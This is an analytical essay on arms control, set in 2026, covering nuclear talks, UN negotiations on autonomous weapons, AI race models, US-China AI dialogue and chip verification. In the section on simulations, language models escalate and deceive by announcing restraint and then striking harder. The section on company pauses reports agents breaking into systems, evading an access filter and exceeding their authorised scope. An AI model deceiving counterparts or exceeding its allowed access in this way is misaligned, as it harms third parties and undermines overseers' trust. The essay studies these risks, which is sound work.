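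Beijing's agreement to discuss nuclear risks in a separate three-way forum was still new, and *Responsible Statecraft*, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington research group that favours military restraint, found it significant. But the magazine judged that the summit had produced more symbols and promises than results, according to a summary by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. China had held arms control talks with the United States in 2023 but suspended them the next year in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Another dispute over Taiwan, which has no seat at the new talks, could end them in the same way.

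### What a dialogue could do

The United States, Russia and China can reduce the risk of accidental war without agreeing on a ratio of weapons. China, for example, can warn the United States before a missile test without giving up weapons or accepting a fixed ranking. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries start with an agreement to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, but China and the United States do not have one with each other. China has rejected calls for new agreements of this kind, but it did warn the United States before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. It could also set up a permanently staffed centre like those the Americans and Russians use to exchange messages.

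The Council also makes a more ambitious suggestion, that all three countries voluntarily keep to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. It thinks China might accept this because, as the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes, China is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it puts a missile in every launcher it has. But a limit that China does not expect to reach would do little to slow its build-up. It would also leave the United States with 700 launchers against as many as 1,400 Russian and Chinese ones, and any of the three countries could still put more warheads on each missile. The limit might mainly be useful for giving planners in all three countries a maximum to work with instead of their worst guesses.

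Nobody had arranged even the simplest talks by late November. The day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting a formal dialogue on arms control, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. He added that the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant, 2026). On 25 November the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but had not yet scheduled any three-way consultations on nuclear risks, the Russian news site Life.ru reported. The leaders had another chance to name negotiators at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

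## Military AI: UN talks on autonomous weapons and simulated crises run by language models

Diplomats from more than 120 countries met in Geneva to try to agree on rules for weapons that choose their own targets, in the same week that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026, when the diplomats agreed to keep working on the problem for two more years. Most countries wanted a treaty, but any country could block it, and some with the strongest reasons to build such weapons did not want one.

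Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers by radio all the way to its target is not autonomous in this sense. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

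### Twelve years of talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its members, now 128 countries, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) lists India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have most often used this rule to block treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the voting records broadly support its account.

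Consensus among the 128 governments in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is difficult even when nearly all of them agree. If each were 97% likely to accept a text, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be about 2%. At 99%, it would be about 28%. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because governments often follow their allies and few small states would block a treaty alone. Requiring consensus also has a benefit, since a treaty that every member accepts would bind the main military powers. The CCW last banned a kind of weapon in 1995, when it prohibited blinding lasers, which no army relied on.

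In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles created no new legal obligations, which helps explain why everyone could accept them.

A group of government experts then spent three years drafting the possible contents of an agreement and finished on 5 September 2026. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, they described an autonomous weapons system as one or more weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. They also wrote that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and their text restricts systems that cannot comply.

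Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on weakening the draft. The experts removed references to ethics, to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable, and to design and development. A rule that covers only use would let a state build and store thousands of autonomous weapons, and its rivals would have to prepare for their use.

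### What the votes measured

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters of a treaty have also taken the issue there. In the table, the figures for the first two votes come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The figures for the third vote, which took place in the Assembly's disarmament committee, come from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

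| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The vote totals changed little after 2024, although the resolutions became more demanding. The 2024 resolution left out treaty negotiations, largely because the United States objected to them, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States and Israel joined those three countries in voting against the 2026 resolution, which called for negotiations.

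China abstained in 2026, as it had in 2023, when the same committee first voted on autonomous weapons (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls calculated ambiguity. India opposed the 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

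Voting for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to little, and not all of the 163 governments that voted for this one went on to press for a treaty in Geneva. By September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, had said they supported moving to negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the November conference launch treaty negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The delegates continued informally to get around this. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

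*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
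| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

The delegates announced the deal an hour later. The experts will report in 2028 and recommend whether the agreement should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

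The countries that wanted a treaty made nearly all the concessions. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico these countries feared leaving with nothing. Russia did not fear this because it preferred to have no rules. Its threat to refuse became more effective as the conference ran out of time, much as the passage of time had helped the side that was already ahead in the talks on multiple warheads.

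Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks and had not acted in good faith, whereas the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept (Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*). Løvold holds the two countries jointly responsible. Both accounts could be right, since the Americans may have been helpful about procedure while opposing binding rules. Russia made it fairly plain that it did not want to promise anything, so it does not quite fit the usual picture of bad faith, in which a government signs a promise it means to break. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind, which may have been true.

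Reports differ on the positions of some other countries. Politico's sources said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a mixture of binding and optional rules and Germany wanted an "international instrument". The Guardian counted France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, but also reported that European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran had expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. Some of this support meant little, because a country could welcome a treaty in Geneva knowing that Russia would block it.

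### What armies were using meanwhile

A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had chosen and killed a person by itself.

Five years later the evidence was still unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say that armies have sometimes used drones that strike independently but have not yet deployed them widely. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) carries a report that humans remain in control for now, "albeit very remotely". Outsiders often cannot tell how involved a person was in a particular attack.

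Ukraine has the clearest examples of partial autonomy. Many drones there have software that takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A person usually still picks the target, but the drone completes the attack if it loses contact with the pilot. In early September, the press also reported that Russia and Ukraine were both testing fleets of autonomous drones. The American defence department set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

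AI has also helped militaries find targets for ordinary weapons faster. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used it to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of their war with Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners could have checked many of those targets in advance, and many people could have shared the work, so each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention. But a human who formally approves every strike may have little time to question the machine's suggestion.

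A UN report found that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure does not separate them from drones that people flew by hand, so it cannot be used to measure the harm linked to autonomy.

### Why automation spreads

Jamming is the most immediate reason to automate. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which its target can try to block. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

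An army whose drones no longer need radio can jam all the frequencies the enemy uses without disabling its own aircraft. The enemy's remotely piloted drones then fail more often, which gives the enemy a stronger reason to automate too. The enemy's jammers also no longer stop incoming drones, so it has to shoot them down.

If a person must approve every shot, the number of people a base needs grows with the number of drones attacking it. Suppose 60 drones reach a base over two minutes, each needs one shot, and a person takes ten seconds to approve a shot. One person can approve 12 shots in two minutes, so five people can handle the attack. If automation lets the attacker launch 600 drones without training more pilots, the base needs 50 people, or guns that fire without approval. Faster drones have a similar effect because they leave less time for each decision.

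A commander can sincerely prefer that humans approve every attack and still give up that rule when the enemy does. This is close to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does. But jamming makes autonomy useful even against an enemy that has none, so armies already at war probably face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Countries at peace have less to lose by waiting to adopt autonomous weapons, and all seven that proposed the negotiations were at peace.

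Autonomous defences could also react to each other. If two navies let their systems fire at anything that seems to be attacking, one mistaken shot could start an exchange of fire before an officer on either side understood what had happened. Letting only fixed defences against missiles and drones fire automatically would reduce this danger, and it would let armies keep the kind of autonomy they can justify most easily.

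### Why a ban would be hard to check

Autonomous weapons are harder to count than missiles because they can differ from piloted weapons only in their software. A drone with the same camera and computer chip may wait for a pilot's approval before attacking or attack without it. A government could remove the autonomous mode before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. Cheating would therefore be quick and hard to catch, a combination that makes agreements hard to sustain in Coe and Vaynman's model.

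Multiple warheads on a missile were also hard to see from outside, but they needed flight tests that satellites and radar could track. Engineers can test much of a drone's targeting software in a computer simulation, or on a flight that looks like an ordinary piloted one.

Inspectors could read a drone's software, but they would learn how it recognises a tank or a soldier, and an enemy could use this to design better camouflage and decoys. The transparency–security trade-off would therefore be severe even if inspectors never saw a secret base. Governments might instead keep sealed records of who approved each strike and open them after a disputed attack. These records could help settle particular accusations, but they would not expose attacks that a government had left out.

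A treaty could also fail to cover some users. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, points out that criminal groups and individuals can buy or build autonomous weapons, which they can hardly do with nuclear weapons.

A treaty could still be useful despite these problems. Many laws of war, including the ban on blinding lasers, restrict conduct without providing for inspectors. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit both autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those aimed directly at people. A clear ban could influence what armies buy and companies export, and it would give soldiers firmer grounds for refusing an order. But drones that keep working under jamming are harder to give up than blinding lasers were.

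Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the Russian veto, but Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join. The cluster munitions ban has survived without them, though Lithuania left it in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might face the same pressure in countries bordering Russia, where the treaty would matter most.

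### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, raise a different problem because armies use them mainly for analysis and advice. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's model Claude in the war with Iran. No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use force, but researchers have tested what the models would do if given that power, partly because an adviser's habits can influence a leader who is short of time.

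In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model play eight fictional countries. Each game lasted 14 turns and started from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each turn, every country could send messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Another model described the results. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each starting point.

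All five models escalated at times, often in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. They also tended to build up arms against each other, even in the scenario that started calmly. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It sometimes produced bizarre justifications, and once cited a desire for peace as the reason for a nuclear attack.

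The results depended partly on the scoring. A nuclear attack added 60 points to a country's escalation score, while a peaceful gesture subtracted only 2, so it took 30 gestures to cancel one attack. Some imbalance is reasonable, because peaceful gestures do not undo a nuclear strike, but it makes the average score a poor measure of how often a model tried to calm things down. The models are also several generations old, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

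Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The simulation sometimes made the chosen action more violent, to imitate the accidents of a real crisis.

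In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, but full-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing. At most, models reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions.

The models also used their announcements to deceive. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, which built its opponent's trust, but it often went further than announced once the crisis became nuclear. An insincere dove behaves the same way in Baliga and Sjöström's model. The payoffs produce the deception in their model, whereas Claude deceived in Payne's games without being told to.

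GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end and lost all of them. When the final turn was known in advance, it escalated sharply near the end and won most of its games. The theory of repeated games predicts this, and time pressure also worked against restraint in July 1914. A model that behaves cautiously in an open-ended test may therefore behave quite differently under a deadline.

### Are the models more aggressive than people?

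The 95% figure means little without knowing what humans would have done in the same game, and Payne's simulation had no human players. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly found from records of war games from the Cold War that the American officials and officers who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but those games had different rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) is the best direct comparison of humans and models. In the study, language models and 214 national security experts faced the same choices in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and models largely agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were more affected by changes in the scenario or instructions. When a model first had to simulate a team discussion, the simulated experts agreed with each other far too readily. A leader who replaced a group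 of advisers with a model would therefore lose much of the benefit of their disagreement.

That study used older models than Payne's, so neither study can settle whether the newest systems are more aggressive than people. Payne's result is limited more by its reliance on a single game design than by the small number of games. If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would still suggest a true rate above about three-quarters. But in every game the models had to play rival leaders in a contest that somebody could win, and their training data included many stories about nuclear crises, in which escalation is more dramatic than quiet withdrawal. A different prompt might have produced much more caution.

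The models also faced no real consequences. Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid in October 1962, and their fear probably helped them to settle. A language model used as a real military adviser would not be afraid, but the people it advised would be, and they could reject its proposals. The simulations are therefore more useful for finding faults, such as a model's habit of changing its behaviour near a deadline, than for estimating the chance of a war.

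### Could AI make a crisis safer?

Many dangerous moments in earlier crises came from slow or mistaken information. Software could have translated Khrushchev's offer of 26 October 1962 or the intercepted Japanese cables of 1941 in seconds, and an officer could have checked a doubtful phrase against the original. AI can also search satellite pictures faster than human analysts, which might make cheating on a treaty easier to detect and reduce the fear of a surprise attack.

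Better warning has limits, however. Suppose that on any given night there is a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear attack, which a warning system would certainly detect, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm. A false alarm would occur about every 27 years, and about 99% of alarms would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, they would occur about every 274 years, which would be a real gain. But about 91% of alarms would still be false, and officers who had never known the system to make a mistake would find it harder to doubt. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed a false alarm in 1983, had reason to doubt his system because he knew it was new.

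AI that finds hidden mobile launchers and submarines could also increase the danger by making a first strike more attractive. Jervis gave the same warning about better methods of hunting submarines. A government could be reassured by software showing that its rival is not preparing to attack, but the software could frighten the rival, which would have to consider what else it can detect.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could honour this agreement and still rely on a machine to warn of an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions and list possible responses.

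## The race to build advanced AI and the talks about it, 2023–2026

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced such a pause, and less than four months later Musk announced a new laboratory, xAI. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace. The American and Chinese governments, each of which wanted to lead in AI, had also agreed to talk about its dangers.

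### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfectly safe). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI has a probability of 1 − s of causing a disaster for everyone.

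A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, A leads B by 0.2 in capability, both know it, and e is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.4. B's expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it let A win. A therefore has to lower its own safety level to stay ahead. A can be sure of winning only at 0.4, because B would then have to go down to 0.2 to win and would gain nothing by it. A wins the race, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

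With a lead of Δ, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster.

| | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Lead of 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Lead of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the example, both teams would be better off if A won with full precautions. A would get 1 instead of 0.4, and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if A took full precautions, B could win with a safety level just under 0.8, so A would have little reason to rely on B's promise to stay behind without some way to enforce it.

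### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, or even their own. A team that has no idea who is ahead knows that cutting precautions slightly will probably not change who wins, but will make its own victory more dangerous. If two teams know they are almost level, a tiny cut decides the race, so each has a reason to take fewer precautions than the other.

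The next table applies their assumptions to two teams with e at 0.5. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

| Range of capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In both rows, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rival's makes the race safer in the first row and more dangerous in the second. More competitors also add to the danger. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows any of them, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams, 33% with three and 60% with five.

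Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish two effects of learning a rival's strength. States that discover they are far apart may compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut more corners. The paper also varies how decisive the race is. In the 2013 model the slightest lead guarantees victory, but here it may only make victory more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. This is mildly reassuring about the commercial market, where the second-place company can still sell its model, but less so if governments believe the winner will dominate the world.

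A trailing state may also use a dangerous technology before anyone has made it safe. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a trailing state may do this if it is both capable and very hostile. If it is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, it waits until it has caught up.

These models leave out the warnings developers get during the race. In the 2013 model, disaster can happen only after someone has won. In 2026, several companies' systems caused serious trouble long before anyone had won, and some companies stopped work in response.

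### What the companies promised and what they did

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the race model predicts, since a team with a large lead can take more precautions without falling behind. If the leading companies are nearly level and all follow this policy, none of them will pause.

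On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days after the essay, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

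Musk's post committed him to nothing. Letting an evaluator inside the company is a more credible signal, because the company risks showing outsiders its plans and mistakes. Evaluators could also make a joint slowdown possible later, since each company would have some way to check whether the others had slowed down.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. These measures concern how carefully companies work more than how fast they advance. Anthropic had launched its Claude Opus 5.5 model ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the signing, though it restricted early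 access.

Several companies did pause on their own:

- In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
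- In late September OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got around a filter on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

Each of these pauses was unilateral and did not depend on a rival stopping too. The companies had their own reasons to pause, because a system that breaks into other people's computers can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Such pauses help when the developer would be harmed by an accident. They are less likely when a model works well for its owner and the danger falls mainly on other people, which is the case that most needs a joint agreement.

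Companies would struggle to make such an agreement by themselves. Competitors that agree to hold back products may break competition law, and a pause by American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | The United States, China and 26 other countries sign a declaration on the risks of advanced AI |
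| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators in New York | A first AI dialogue within the trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
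| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | A spoken understanding on military AI |

In Geneva, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, the chief trade negotiators, led the talks when they resumed in 2026, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. This arrangement gave the AI talks two senior leaders who already met often, but it also tied AI safety to tariffs and chips, which the two governments use to pressure each other.

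After Xi's visit, the two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Both said it would cover risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately set a limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

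In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the agreement did not list these subjects. Some people in China were interested in them, however. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

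In the race models, the harmful information is about who is ahead, so sharing test methods avoids much of the danger. A government can explain how it checks whether an AI system will help make a weapon without revealing how capable its best system is. If the method makes precautions easier, both sides can take more of them without falling behind.

### The incident channel

Bessent said the channel would let each government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its AI models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. They also had not announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

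Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

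The choice matters because intrusions of the milder kind have already happened. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, though it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A similar intrusion in China would call for a warning under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's, in which case the Chinese might discover it themselves and mistake it for espionage.

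Triolo also noted that each government would first need its own companies to report incidents to it. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev learned of dangerous incidents through their own armed forces, but an AI accident may begin at a private company that has not yet noticed it or hopes to fix it quietly.

Even a prompt warning may not be believed, because a government whose model has attacked a foreign power grid will call it an accident whether or not it ordered the attack. The warning is more convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed the attack, or if it includes technical details that help the victim stop it, but those details may also reveal how the model works. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during a crisis, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

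### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" involving AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second statement would allow an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, which the first would rule out.

The understanding does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Chinese state media reported Xi calling on both countries to keep AI under human control, so the two accounts are at least compatible. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check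 compliance. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was also impossible to verify, but it was narrower and both governments put it in writing.

The summit produced no major breakthrough on technology. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Trump said that he and Xi wanted "joint guardrails" but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

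On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for the 27th. It is unclear whether that round took place. By 4 December China's foreign ministry was accusing the United States of building a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

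Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. That seems plausible for binding limits, but it is less obviously true of the incident channel, which mostly lacks practical elements such as a staff and a threshold.

### Talks and the pace of the technology

About 28 months passed between the Geneva and New York meetings. METR, an American research group, estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, are about four months.

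| Interval between AI talks | Growth if the length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva to New York, 28 months | 16 times | 128 times |
| New York to the planned round of 27 November, about 10 weeks | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |

The figures for the longer interval are rough. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026, and most of its tasks involve software. Even by the slower estimate, officials preparing for Geneva were discussing much weaker systems than those of 2026.

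Frequent meetings would largely solve the problem of agreements going out of date as AI advances. Some agreements, such as a promise that humans will decide on nuclear war, do not need updating when models become more capable. But developers may have moved on from a particular kind of model by the time diplomats have defined it, so a limit on that kind would need updating.

### Why dual-use technology resists limits

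Most AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Ships and rockets are dual-use too, and governments have still managed to limit some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit than others.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a government needs more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector may see. The table shows how the two properties combine.

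| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right the "dead zone" because the transparency–security trade-off is worst there. Governments need thorough inspection, but accepting it poses the greatest risk to their security. Of the 24 military technologies they examined, governments had failed to reach agreements on nearly all of those in the dead zone.

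The researchers' evidence does not prove that technology caused the failures. Drones and cyber weapons are also relatively new and very useful, so governments might have refused limits on them even with perfect inspection. The researchers classified the technologies themselves, so the classifications depend partly on their judgement.

AI software fits the dead zone well. The same model can help a hospital write reports and help an army choose targets, and banks, schools and weapons factories may all use it. An agreement could avoid part of this difficulty by limiting the size of all training runs instead of banning military ones, so that inspectors would not have to work out what a model was for. The major drawback is that governments would have to limit medical and commercial AI too.

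### Counting chips instead of reading models

Much current work on verification focuses on the chips that developers use to train AI. The largest training runs need many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make and which use a great deal of electricity. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep short records of the models they train. Inspectors would check the records on a sample of chips against the training runs the owner had declared. The records would identify the model, so inspectors would not need to take the model itself.

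Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they find none of the 10,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they would catch the cheating about 95% of the time. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, random checks like these would raise the chance of detection without revealing much that an enemy could use.

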